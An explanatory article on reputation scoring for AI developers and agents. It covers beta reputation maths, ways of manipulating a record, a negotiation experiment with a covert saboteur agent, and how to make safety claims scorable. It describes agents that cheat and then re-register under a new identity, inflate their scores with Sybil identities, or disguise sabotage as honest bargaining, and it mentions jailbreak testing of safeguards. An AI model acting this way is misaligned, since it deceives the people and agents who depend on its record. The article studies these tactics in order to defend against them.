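# Reputation and trust scores for AI developers and agents, and how they are manipulated

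## What reputation systems do, and what they would rate in AI

A reputation system collects reports about how a party has behaved, combines them into a score or summary, and publishes the result so that people who have never dealt with that party can judge how far to rely on it. Seller ratings on shopping sites are a familiar example. In AI, such a system could rate developers, which make public claims about how safe their models are. It could also rate AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf and have begun to buy and sell services among themselves.

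According to *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000), a reputation system helps people decide whom to trust, encourages trustworthy behaviour, and discourages the unskilled and the dishonest from taking part. It encourages good conduct because a seller who expects the next buyer to read about this sale has a reason to handle it well. Resnick and colleagues call this the "shadow of the future", a phrase they borrow from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. People who trade every week already have this incentive, but strangers who will meet only once have it only if the buyer can leave a report for later buyers.

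Without reputation systems, buyers can't tell good sellers from bad, so they refuse to pay anyone the full price. Careful sellers then leave because other sellers' faults lower the price they get, and the result is what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons".

### From gossip to eBay

*The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) notes that most ancient and medieval communities relied on word of mouth to keep trade going before states had courts that could enforce a contract. The best-studied online version is eBay's Feedback Forum, which Pierre Omidyar announced on 26 February 1996 in a letter to users of the auction site he had launched the previous September. In the letter, which eBay has republished, he reported close to 10,000 auctions so far and only a few dozen complaints. The forum gave users the job of dealing with complaints, which Omidyar had been doing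 himself. *Why Pierre Omidyar Launched the eBay Feedback System* (EcommerceBytes) quotes his later recollection that he felt like a parent settling fights between brothers.

After an eBay sale, the buyer and seller could each give the other +1, 0 or −1 and add a short comment. The site showed each user's running total beside their screen name, which could be a pseudonym. In an early data set cited by Dellarocas, covering five months of trading, 89% of buyer-seller pairs dealt with each other only once, so hardly any buyers had their own experience of a seller to go on. Buyers left feedback on 52.1% of sales, and 99.1% of that feedback was positive.

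The 99.1% figure overstates the rate of honest dealing on eBay. Resnick and colleagues point out that buyers commonly tried to negotiate before they complained, and that some kept quiet for fear of a retaliatory rating. Buyers generally reported only really bad conduct, so later buyers could not avoid the sellers who caused moderate discontent.

Ratings on eBay probably affected sales, though the evidence is mixed. Dellarocas tabulated 14 studies of the question. Positive feedback raised the price of Pentium chips and Palm Pilots, but one study of coin auctions found no significant effect of positive or negative feedback. In a controlled field experiment with vintage postcards, an established seller got higher prices than newcomers, while small amounts of negative feedback made little difference among the newcomers. A good reputation thus raised prices for at least some goods, which gives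 sellers a reason to earn or fake one.

### The steps from a claim to a decision

Reputation systems vary widely in their details but share a basic structure. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) divides any such system into a formula, a procedure that computes it and a means of delivering the result. The system takes in information from its sources, and somebody uses the result to make a decision.

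1. A party makes a claim or enters into a transaction. This is the rated party: the developer, model or agent whose record is at issue. On eBay the claim is the seller's listing. In AI it is a safety claim, meaning a statement by a developer or agent about its own safety or conduct that later events can bear out or contradict.
2. An event occurs that counts for or against the claim. This is the outcome.
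3. A rater, which means whoever reports an outcome, puts it on the record. The rater may be a customer, an auditor or a monitoring program.
4. The system adds the report to the evidence so far. In the simplest case the evidence is a pair of counts, r for positive outcomes and s for negative ones.
5. The system computes a score from the counts and publishes it.
6. Someone reads the score and decides whether to buy, deploy, delegate or stay away.

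*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposes a rule, based on probability theory, for calculating a score from past outcomes. Without prior knowledge of the party, the score after r good outcomes and s bad ones is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), so seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8.

A reputation system can calculate scores correctly and still fail. Resnick and colleagues name three minimum requirements: parties that last long enough to expect future dealings, someone to collect feedback and pass it on, and people who use that feedback when choosing whom to deal with. eBay met all three imperfectly. For instance, users could leave their old record behind by registering again under a new pseudonym.

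### Trust, reputation and grades

Trust and reputation are different, though people use the words almost interchangeably. Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* describes reputation as a collective measure that draws on reports from a whole community, and trust as one party's expectation about another. Someone can therefore say "I trust you despite your bad reputation" when they have private knowledge, usually first-hand experience, that outweighs the community's reports.

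Trust also depends on what is at stake. Jøsang imagines an old, worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would do so in a real fire, although the rope is no more likely to hold. Jøsang calls the estimate that the rope will hold "reliability trust" and the willingness to depend on it "decision trust". A reputation score can supply the estimate, but the person deciding has to weigh the stakes. A score of 0.99 may be high enough for an agent that looks up exchange rates but too low for one that controls a company's bank account.

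The score alone also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Seven good outcomes and one bad give 0.8, and so do 79 good and 19 bad. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) treat a reputation's level (the score) and its maturity (the amount of evidence) as separate quantities, and assume that customers send more business to a party that has more of either.

A score for outcomes also differs from a grade for policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts give AI companies letter grades for their practices in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. A company can earn a good mark for a well-written safety framework before any event has tested it. eWeek cautions in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the index does not certify how safely individual models perform in production. Good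 policies may well lead to good outcomes, but checking this requires a record of outcomes.

### Developers and agents as rated parties

Leading AI developers mostly meet the first of Resnick and colleagues' conditions, a lasting identity. They are few and well known. The Future of Life Institute graded nine of them, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) covered 16 companies. A firm with a famous brand and customers under contract cannot easily drop its name and start again under a new one.

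Developers' commitments are hard to score because they tend to be broad and because companies change them. Scoring the eight pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023 took a detailed rubric. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) likewise says that developers revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally. If a company withdraws a pledge before the time comes to keep it, a system that scores only outcomes would have nothing to record.

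The outcomes that matter most are also rare. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not give serious help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon, and two years pass without a known case. The score depends almost entirely on what someone chose beforehand to count as one positive outcome. It is 2/3 if the claim counts once, 3/4 if each year counts, and above 0.99999 if each of a million conversations counts. Unless the designers give grave outcomes extra weight, a catastrophic breach adds 1 to s, the same as a late parcel. If each of the million conversations counts, one such breach still leaves the score above 0.99999.

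The situation for agents is almost the reverse. The markets in which they trade are young. Gatta and colleagues date x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service as part of an ordinary web request, to May 2025, and ERC-8004, a proposal for public registries of agents' identities and ratings, to that August. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 66.1 million x402 payments between 23 March and 26 August 2026, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The median payment was one cent. These researchers work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar in which most such payments settle, so they have a stake in the market's importance. They also counted buyers and providers by address, and one person can hold many addresses. Still, the average is roughly 1,300 payments per provider, and no AI developer's safety claims face a checkable test nearly that often.

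A payment is only weak evidence of satisfaction, though. Ramji and colleagues cite a total of fewer than 4,000 voluntary ratings on the blockchain, a tiny fraction of the number of payments. On eBay, by comparison, buyers left feedback on half of sales. Buyers may see little reason to rate a purchase that costs a cent.

A more serious problem is that an agent can escape a bad record by changing its identity. Suppose an agent that sells exchange-rate lookups has got 20 right and 80 wrong. Its score is 21/102, about 0.21, based on a hundred observations, which is more than enough to warn customers off. The owner then abandons the agent's address and registers a new one, which has no record and so scores 1/2. The evidence and the formula were sound, but the bad record is now tied to an address nobody uses. In a theoretical model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent can stay honest and keep the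 future income that its reputation brings, or it can cheat once, take what customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. Reputation restrains the agent only if the lost income and the cost of starting again outweigh the gain from cheating, and cheap new identities reduce that cost.

The two settings overlap somewhat. A well-known developer's new models have no record of their own, and an agent that a named bank operates under contract is about as accountable as the bank. Gatta and colleagues emphasise whether an economically accountable person or organisation stands behind the identity, which seems a better guide than the label "developer" or "agent".

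### How parties manipulate a record

Most of the ways to corrupt a reputation system were familiar from online markets and file-sharing networks well before AI agents traded anything. The main ones are these:

- Whitewashing is dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one.
- Sybil identities are many identities that one party controls and presents as independent.
- False praise is a favourable report that the rated party's conduct did not earn, often one that the party arranged for itself.
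- False blame is an unfavourable report that the conduct did not earn, usually filed to damage a rival.
- Exploiting a good record is behaving well until others rely on the score and then cheating while the score is still high.
- Evidence shaping is influencing which claims, tests and incidents enter the record, without necessarily falsifying any of them.

In practice people combine them. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious just before the purchase went through. A system that checked every report for accuracy could have removed the mutual praise, and with it some of their standing, but it would still have shown two sellers with satisfied customers. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset its owner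 can use up in one large fraud.

Whitewashing and Sybil attacks depend on identities that are easy to create, so they are mainly a problem for agent markets. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found Sybil feedback inflating scores in ERC-8004's live registries. A large developer has less use for a false name, but it can easily shape evidence because it writes its own safety claims, runs many of its own tests and often learns of an incident before outsiders do. Hoffman and colleagues sort attacks into five classes (self-promotion, whitewashing, slander, combinations of these, and denial of service), and evidence shaping does not fit neatly into any of them. Their survey concentrates on peer-to-peer networks, where a participant can check directly whether a file arrived.

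## How a beta reputation score is computed

A beta reputation score estimates the probability that a party's next outcome will be good from counts of its past good and bad outcomes. eBay's running total was cruder because it simply subtracted negative ratings from positive ones, so a seller with 60 positive ratings and a seller with 160 positive and 100 negative ones would both show 60. Jøsang and Ismail's score has a short core formula and optional operations for combining raters, discounting unreliable ones and giving older evidence less weight.

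### From counts to a probability

Suppose an agent sells exchange-rate lookups, and each lookup is correct with some fixed probability p. Customers can't see p, so they have to infer which values of p would make the outcomes they see likely. If p were 0.9, seven right answers followed by a wrong one would have probability 0.9^7 × 0.1, or about 0.048. If p were 0.5, the probability would be about 0.004. This sequence is therefore roughly twelve times as likely if p is 0.9 as if p is 0.5. In general, a given sequence of r good outcomes and s bad ones has probability p^r × (1 − p)^s.

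Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a belief about p. It starts from a prior, which says how plausible each value of p was before any outcome came in, multiplies each value's plausibility by the likelihood of the record, and rescales the result so that the total is 1. Jøsang and Ismail use a uniform prior, under which all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at the start. (Other priors are possible, and the choice matters most for newcomers.) The result is the beta density:

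f(p) = Γ(r + s + 2) / (Γ(r + 1) × Γ(s + 1)) × p^r × (1 − p)^s

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers. It is used here only to make the area under the curve equal 1. Statisticians write this density as Beta(r + 1, s + 1). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so updating means adding the number of good outcomes to the first parameter and the number of bad outcomes to the second. A scoring program has to store only two numbers per party.

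The score (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) is the mean of this density. For seven good outcomes and one bad one, the density is 72 × p^7 × (1 − p) and the mean is 8/10. The density peaks at r/(r + s), here 7/8 or 0.875, and the mean is lower because the density has a long tail towards lower values. Jøsang and Ismail mistakenly call 0.8, the mean, the "most likely value" of p.

The mean is still the better score, because it equals the probability that the next outcome will be good, averaged over all possible values of p and weighted by how plausible each one is. The peak would be misleading for short records. After a single good outcome, the peak is 1, which would mean certainty from one observation, while the mean is 2/3.

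Jøsang and Ismail also rescale the score to run from −1 to +1, so that an unknown party scores 0. The formula becomes (r − s)/(r + s + 2), and the party with seven good outcomes and one bad scores 0.6, which is equivalent to 0.8 on the original 0-to-1 scale.

An outcome can be partly good and partly bad, so a half-satisfied customer can add 0.5 to each count. A rating can also have a weight w, so that it adds a total of w to the two counts. Jøsang and Ismail suggest setting w by the value of the transaction. If a one-cent lookup had a weight of 0.01, a hundred perfect lookups would add only 1 to r. Somebody building a record on trivial sales in order to cheat on a large one would then need far more trivial sales.

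### How much evidence stands behind the score

A record of 18 good and 2 bad outcomes and a record of 180 good and 20 bad both have a success rate of 90%, but their scores are 0.864 and 0.896. The shorter record scores lower because the prior, which counts as one good and one bad outcome, makes up a larger share of its total.

The two densities differ more in their spread. The standard deviation of p is the square root of m(1 − m)/(r + s + 3), where m is the score. This is about 0.072 for the short record and 0.021 for the long one, so a true success rate of 0.75 would be unremarkable for the first party and very surprising for the second.

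A cautious buyer can therefore base the decision on a lower credible bound, a value that p exceeds with some chosen probability, given the prior and the record. At 95%, the bound is about 0.73 for the short record and 0.86 for the long one. The bound can also reverse a ranking. An agent with four good outcomes and no bad ones has a score of 0.83, ahead of an agent with 80 good and 20 bad at 0.79. Their lower bounds are about 0.55 and 0.73, so a buyer who would be seriously harmed by a bad outcome should pick the second.

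*CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) uses a quicker version of this idea to decide which of several AI agents should get a task. It ranks candidates by their mean minus γ times their standard deviation, with γ set to 0.5. An agent hands the task to a peer only if the peer's score is more than 0.05 higher than its own. The agent with 80 good and 20 bad outcomes scores 0.774, slightly above the 0.763 of the agent with four good outcomes. A γ of 0.5 is a mild penalty, roughly equivalent to ranking agents by their 30th percentile, and someone guarding against a serious loss would want a larger one. Any such penalty makes it harder for new agents to get their first work, because their records are short.

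A reputation system can also report the amount of evidence as a separate number next to the score. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) defines certainty as the area under the beta density and above the flat line of the uniform prior. Certainty is 0 for a party with no record and 0.25 after one bad outcome. It rises as evidence accumulates and falls as the evidence conflicts. For example, seven good outcomes and one bad give about 0.54, while four of each give about 0.41.

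Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed for reasoning with incomplete evidence, splits the same record into three parts that add up to 1:

- belief: b = r/(r + s + 2)
- disbelief: d = s/(r + s + 2)
- uncertainty: u = 2/(r + s + 2)

Seven good outcomes and one bad give a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2. For 79 good and 19 bad, the values are 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02. Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives the score, which is 0.8 in both cases. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' definition, uncertainty here depends only on the number of outcomes, so it is the same for four good and four bad as for seven good and one bad. Which definition is better probably depends on whether conflicting evidence indicates an erratic party or just a mediocre one.

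### Combining and discounting raters

Jøsang and Ismail pool reports from several raters by adding up the counts. If one customer reports four good outcomes and one bad, and another reports six good and none bad, the pooled record is 10 good and 1 bad, and the score is 11/13, about 0.85. Averaging the two customers' separate scores would give 0.79, which is too low because it counts the prior twice. The order of the reports doesn't affect the result.

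Plain addition gives a stranger's report the same weight as that of a long-trusted customer. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to discount each report by the rater's own record, using the three-part form. If the system's belief in the rater is B, it multiplies the belief and disbelief in the report by B and turns everything else into uncertainty. A distrusted rater's praise therefore counts for little, but it never turns into blame. Translated back into counts, a rater with record (R, S) who reports (r, s) contributes:

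r′ = 2Rr / ((S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R)

s′ = 2Rs / ((S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R)

If a rater with eight good outcomes and no bad ones reports ten good outcomes for another party, the report counts as 160/40, or 4, good outcomes. With no other evidence, the rated party's score is then 5/6, instead of the 11/12 it would be if all ten counted in full. A report from a rater with no record adds nothing to the score.

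The formula also keeps each report's contribution below 2R/(S + 2), which is 8 for this rater, however many good outcomes the report claims. But a rater can exceed this limit by filing many reports if the system discounts each one separately. Ten reports of one good outcome would each add 0.73, or 7.3 in total, whereas a single report of all ten outcomes would add 4. A thousand single-outcome reports would add 727. Jøsang and Ismail's own illustration discounts single-outcome reports separately. Elsewhere they warn against counting the same record more than once, and reusing the rater's record for each report is very similar. Totaling each rater's reports before discounting them preserves the limit.

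*A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) describes a simpler rule, which multiplies the reported counts by the trust placed in the rater. If that trust is the rater's score, the rater with eight good outcomes has a score of 0.9, and its ten reported outcomes count as 9. This rule is easier to explain, but an unknown rater has a score of 1/2, so half of the outcomes it reports still count. This gives people a reason to create extra accounts where accounts are free.

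Neither rule specifies what the rater's record should measure. In Jøsang and Ismail's framework, the centre uses the rater's general reputation, which comes from its conduct in transactions, but an honest seller may be a careless or spiteful reviewer. Wang and colleagues keep a separate record of how accurate each rater's past reports have been. They compare each report with what the customer then experiences and record the result as partly good and partly bad, in proportions that depend on how close the report was. The credit or penalty grows with the rater's certainty, so a confident report that proves wrong counts more heavily against the rater than a tentative one that is equally wrong.

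### Forgetting old outcomes

A party may change, and old outcomes then mislead. Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor λ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks the existing evidence each time new evidence arrives:

new r = λ × old r + latest good outcomes

new s = λ × old s + latest bad outcomes

With λ = 1, every report keeps its full weight, and with λ = 0, only the latest report counts. At λ = 0.9, a report ten steps old has about a third of its original weight. Because the formula is recursive, the system doesn't have to store the history.

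Suppose an agent delivers 25 good outcomes and then only bad ones. Without forgetting, its score is 0.96 after the good outcomes and takes 25 bad ones to fall to 0.5. With λ = 0.9, the score is 0.91 after the good outcomes and falls below 0.5 at the seventh bad one.

Responding this quickly also limits how much evidence the score can accumulate. If each step adds one unit, the total can never exceed 1 + λ + λ² + ..., which is 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.9 the limit is 10, so the score can never rise above 11/12, or about 0.917, however long the party behaves perfectly. A buyer who insists on 0.99 would turn everyone away. For that score to be reachable, λ has to be about 0.99, and the score then takes much longer to reflect bad behavior.

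Designers also have to choose when to reduce the weight of old reports. Jøsang and Ismail do so with each new report. Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, do so once per time period, so the score of a party that stops trading drifts back towards that of an unknown party. This makes sense for a dormant agent whose software may have changed, but it also lets a party with a bad record improve its score by waiting. Wang and colleagues object to setting λ by hand, since the right value depends on how much the party's behaviour changes. Their method adjusts the weight of past behaviour according to how well it has predicted recent behaviour.

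### What the formula assumes

The core formula treats p as a constant. Liu writes the beta model as a special case of a more general model, in which a party's trustworthiness can change between observations, with that change set to zero. Forgetting is a workaround for this assumption. The alternative is to model the change directly, for example by letting p take a small random step each period, but then adding up counts no longer works and a program usually has to approximate the answer by simulation. Wang and colleagues also assume that a party doesn't respond to incentives or treat some customers worse than others. An agent that cheats only on large orders violates both conditions.

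The formula also treats outcomes as independent, given p. This assumption is weak for AI systems because one program can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of outcomes and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If an agent answers 200 near-identical requests and ρ is just 0.1, the outcomes carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Entering all 200 into the beta formula would make the score's standard deviation too small.

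Raters can be dependent too. If five monitoring agents run on the same language model, they are likely to overlook the same faults, and adding up their reports counts one opinion five times. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in debates where several agents answer the same question and a program combines their answers. The system groups agents that share an underlying model and limits each group's total influence. On a set of competition mathematics problems with malicious agents taking part, it was correct about 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the best of the alternatives, which included beta reputation. The system also checks each answer with a small verifier model, so the limit on groups may account for only part of the gain. It also requires information about which agents share a model, which a rated party or a rater may prefer to hide.

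The beta formula doesn't check whether reports are true or whether participants keep the same identity. Discounting gives less weight to reports from raters with a bad record, but it doesn't detect lies from raters with a good one, so separate filters are needed for those. Jøsang and Ismail assume that an authentication mechanism stops participants from changing their identity.

### Graded outcomes and different kinds of task

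Two counts can't show the difference between a party that is always average and one that is alternately excellent and dreadful. Jøsang and Haller extend the method to any number of rating levels with the Dirichlet distribution, which does for several outcomes what the beta distribution does for two. The system keeps one count for each level. With k levels and equal priors, the estimated probability of level i is:

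S(i) = (R(i) + 2/k) / (R(1) + ... + R(k) + 2)

In one example, a service gets five ratings at the bottom of a five-level scale and five at the top, while another gets ten ratings of "average". The first service has a probability of 0.45 for each extreme, and the second has 0.87 for the middle level. If the system reduces each set of probabilities to a single number from 0 to 1, both services score 0.5, and the score no longer shows that the first service's ratings were split.

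The 2 in the formula is the total weight of the prior, and Jøsang and Haller keep it at 2 however many rating levels there are. A uniform prior would give each level a weight of 1, so with 100 levels the prior would weigh as much as 100 real ratings. A party that got the same rating 100 times in a row would then have an estimated probability of only about one half of getting it again.

For safety claims, separate levels could keep minor and grave policy breaches in different counts. The formula doesn't set how many minor breaches equal one grave breach, so whoever combines the levels into a single score has to decide.

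A single global score also assumes that an agent is equally trustworthy on every task, which is false for specialists, as Qiao points out in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026). Suppose an agent has succeeded on 95 of 100 short coding jobs and 2 of 10 long ones. Its pooled score is 0.875, but its score on long jobs alone is 0.25. Qiao keeps a separate beta record for each combination of skill and context. Context includes the task's difficulty, whether its steps depend on each other, and whether it needs tools. On SWE-bench Lite, a test made of real software bugs, teams using this method resolved 31.4% of the problems, compared with 22.3% for teams using one fixed rating per skill. The models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and Qiao assumes that agents cooperate and don't manipulate their ratings.

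Splitting the record leaves many categories nearly empty. A hierarchical Bayesian model deals with this by assuming that an agent's success rates in different categories come from a common distribution, and estimating that distribution from all the categories together. The less evidence there is in a category, the more its estimate depends on the others. Qiao uses a light version in which an empty category starts with the equivalent of at most two outcomes from a neighbouring one. If the true success rates in the two categories differ by 0.6, the resulting error is at most 0.06 once the agent has 18 outcomes in the category itself. Liu describes a similar two-layer model for individuals and the groups they belong to.

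However, *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* calls borrowing a channel for laundering reputation, because a dishonest agent can build a good record on easy tasks and use it to gain trust on tasks where it hasn't earned any. Stronger borrowing makes such a record more useful to the agent.

### A test with negotiating language models

In most conversations, no automatic check can tell whether a party has behaved well. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) used language models to make that judgement and ordinary code to do the arithmetic. Five agents negotiated over a project with five issues and four options for each. A deal needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds. One party secretly wanted no deal and had to disguise its obstruction as honest bargaining. The same five agents played 20 different games, and the experimenters ran this 20-game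 series ten times per condition. Every game had at least seven possible deals that all four honest parties could accept.

After each game, every agent read the public transcript and counted the good and bad events for each of the others. Accepting an offer that met one's own stated conditions was a good event. Raising a new objection without explanation, after the others had dealt with the old one, was a bad event. Being firm was not in itself a bad event. The code rescaled the counts so that each game with any events added one unit of evidence, applied a forgetting factor of 0.9, and computed the usual score. For instance, if an agent reported three good events and one bad in the first game, the code added 0.75 and 0.25, and trust rose from 0.5 to 1.75/3, or 0.58. Total evidence stayed below 10, which kept trust between 1/12 and 11/12. The negotiating models carried over only these scores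 from one game to the next.

Sarker and colleagues compared the beta method with two methods that let the model compute trust itself, one from a fixed rubric and one from criteria of its own choosing. They counted a detection when an honest agent trusted the saboteur less than each of the other three. In the main setting, with two hard bargainers and two more accommodating agents, the beta method detected the saboteur in 89.5–95.4% of assessments. Gemini-2.5-Flash did better with its own criteria (about 98%) and worse with the rubric (74–77%), while Grok-4.1-Fast did better with the rubric and worse with its own criteria. The beta method was therefore the safest choice for someone who didn't know which approach would suit a model. But it wasn't reliable in every condition. When Grok ran without its reasoning mode, the beta method's detection rate was 74–82%, below that of both alternatives.

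Detection here means ranking the parties correctly, and the scores themselves were weaker evidence against the saboteur. With the beta method, Gemini and Grok gave honest parties an average trust of 0.75–0.80 and the saboteur 0.42–0.51, about what a stranger would get. The models readily reported good events but recorded far fewer bad ones against the saboteur. An agent that saw only the saboteur's score would have had little warning.

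Sarker and colleagues also recomputed trust from the same evidence with other forgetting factors. Detection averaged 86.5% with a factor of 0.5, 91.0% with 0.9 and 89.8% with no forgetting. The factor made little difference, perhaps because the saboteur had the same goal throughout.

Knowing who the saboteur was did little to help agents reach a deal. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal when agents had no trust scores, beta scores without advice, or beta scores with instructions on using them.

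| Model and honest parties | No trust scores | Beta scores only | Beta scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 35.5 | 68.5 |

Scores without instructions made no statistically clear improvement for either model. With instructions, Grok's agreement rate rose to 68.5%, which was a statistically clear improvement. The gain came from using the scores better, since the scores themselves were hardly more informative. Sarker and colleagues showed this by giving agents with instructions the trust scores that Grok had formed without them, which raised agreement from 35.5% to 66.0%. The instructions still needed real information to work, because Grok reached agreement in only 49.0% of the same games when every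 trust score was fixed at 0.5.

The voting rule explains much of the failure. A deal could survive one rejection, and the saboteur usually cast it, so one honest party holding out for better terms was enough to block a deal that all the honest parties could accept. This happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores in the main setting, and in up to 48% of Grok's. The party holding out had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. Gemini ignored or overrode its trust scores in at least 74% of these votes, which is probably why instructions helped it so little.

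## Turning safety claims into outcomes that can be scored

The beta formula needs counts of good and bad outcomes, so someone has to decide what to count. This is easy for an agent that sells exchange-rate lookups, because each rate is either right or wrong. But a developer's promise to "deploy models responsibly" contains nothing a scorer can count. Even "our safeguards prevent misuse" doesn't specify how much misuse would refute it, over what period, or who would judge.

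### What to settle before scoring a claim

The wording has to be exact enough for two people to reach the same verdict. In one of their 2023 pledges to the White House, AI companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the text. One question is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, which is still vague, and the researchers worked out more specific criteria as their scorers disagreed. That is reasonable in a one-off study, but in a standing reputation system, criteria written after the evidence is in would invite accusations of favouritism.

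Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, suggest stating safety claims in a stricter form, "the model reliably does X in context C". An outside verifier must be able to decide whether the model does X, using test cases the verifier controls, and an independent body sets the minimum pass mark before testing starts.

A claim also needs a time window and a rule for failures discovered after the window closes. The sensible rule is to count a failure in the period when it happened and correct that period's score.

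Exposure is the number of times a safety claim could have failed. For a claim that a chatbot refuses to help with weapons, only conversations in which someone sought that help count, and the developer may not know how many there were. Conversations about recipes or homework add no exposure, even if there are a million of them.

The definition of failure needs a fixed threshold. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests safeguards, uses "jailbreak" for any technique that gets past them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal only if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology. A technique that works on 70% of them would also be alarming, but it would not count as universal.

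The right severity weight depends on how the scorer counts exposure. Suppose a scorer wants one grave breach to bring an otherwise perfect score down to 0.9. If the record contains 100 good outcomes, the breach needs a weight of about 11. If it contains a million, the breach needs a weight of about 111,000. A weight chosen without regard to exposure can leave the score almost unchanged or push it close to zero.

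Finally, someone has to judge whether an incident contradicts a safety claim. The developer usually knows most about the incident and has the most to lose from an unfavourable ruling. Outside judges are more credible but slower, and there may be too many incidents for them to read. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes one response, using language models to sort incident reports into standard categories. The tracker's staff ran a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers, since a classifier that disagrees with experts would distort any score based on it. Sorting reports is easier than judging them, which also requires establishing whether a report is true and which claim it contradicts.

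### Four kinds of claim

The wordings in this table are invented examples of claims that a scorer could use.

| Kind of claim | Scorable wording | One unit of exposure | What counts as failure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commitment kept | "We will publish safety test results within 30 days of every model release." | One release | No results by day 30 | Anyone who can read the developer's website |
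| A safeguard that holds | "Testers using this toolkit will not find a universal jailbreak for under $10,000." | One round of testing | A cheaper universal jailbreak | Outside testers |
| A capability threshold not crossed | "Given a week of expert help, the model will not complete any of these ten attacks." | One full attempt by experts | One completed attack | Testers who keep the tasks secret |
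| A risk graded "low" | "The chance of a serious incident in the next 12 months is 2%." | One forecast | No single event; poor accuracy over many forecasts | A panel that classifies incidents |

Commitments are easiest to score when they set a date and a deliverable. Conditional ones are harder. If a developer promises to pause training if a model reaches a certain level of danger, the promise isn't tested until a model reaches that level, and the developer shouldn't earn credit for keeping it before then.

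Missing evidence also makes scoring difficult. Suppose a scorer confirms that a company kept 15 commitments but finds no evidence about 15 others. If the score is (kept + 1) / (total + 2), counting the unknowns as failures gives 16/32, or 0.5, while leaving them out gives 16/17, or 0.94. Neither figure describes the company well, so the scorer should publish the number of unknowns next to the score.

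A safeguard claim has to specify the attacker. A model may withstand an amateur who copies techniques from a forum, but a specialist may jailbreak it within a day. For some of the models FAR.AI tested, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

In a test of a capability threshold, one completed attack proves that the model has the capability, but a hundred failed attempts may only show that the testers used poor prompts or gave up too soon. The claim therefore has to include the testers' effort. If someone finds a better way of using the same model months later, whether that refutes the claim depends on its wording. It would refute "the model cannot carry out these attacks", but not the example in the table, which covers only a week of expert help.

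A "low" risk grade is almost impossible to refute, because unlikely events sometimes happen, so the grade needs to include a number. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint about safety frameworks and recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

### Scoring claims that carry a probability

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability f, the score is (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better.

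Suppose several developers each release ten models and state, for each one, the probability of a serious safeguard failure within 90 days.

| Forecasts | Average score if two models fail | Average score if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for all ten | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 5% for all ten | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| 20% for all ten | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| 60% for two models, 10% for eight | 0.040 (if those two fail) | 0.080 |

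When two models fail, the developer that forecast 20% scores better than those that forecast 0% or 5%, because its forecasts match the actual rate. The developer that picked out the two risky models scores far better than all three. A beta score would give all four developers the same score, since each has eight good outcomes and two bad ones.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true probability is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when f equals p. A developer that believes the risk is 20% and announces 5% adds 0.0225 to its expected score.

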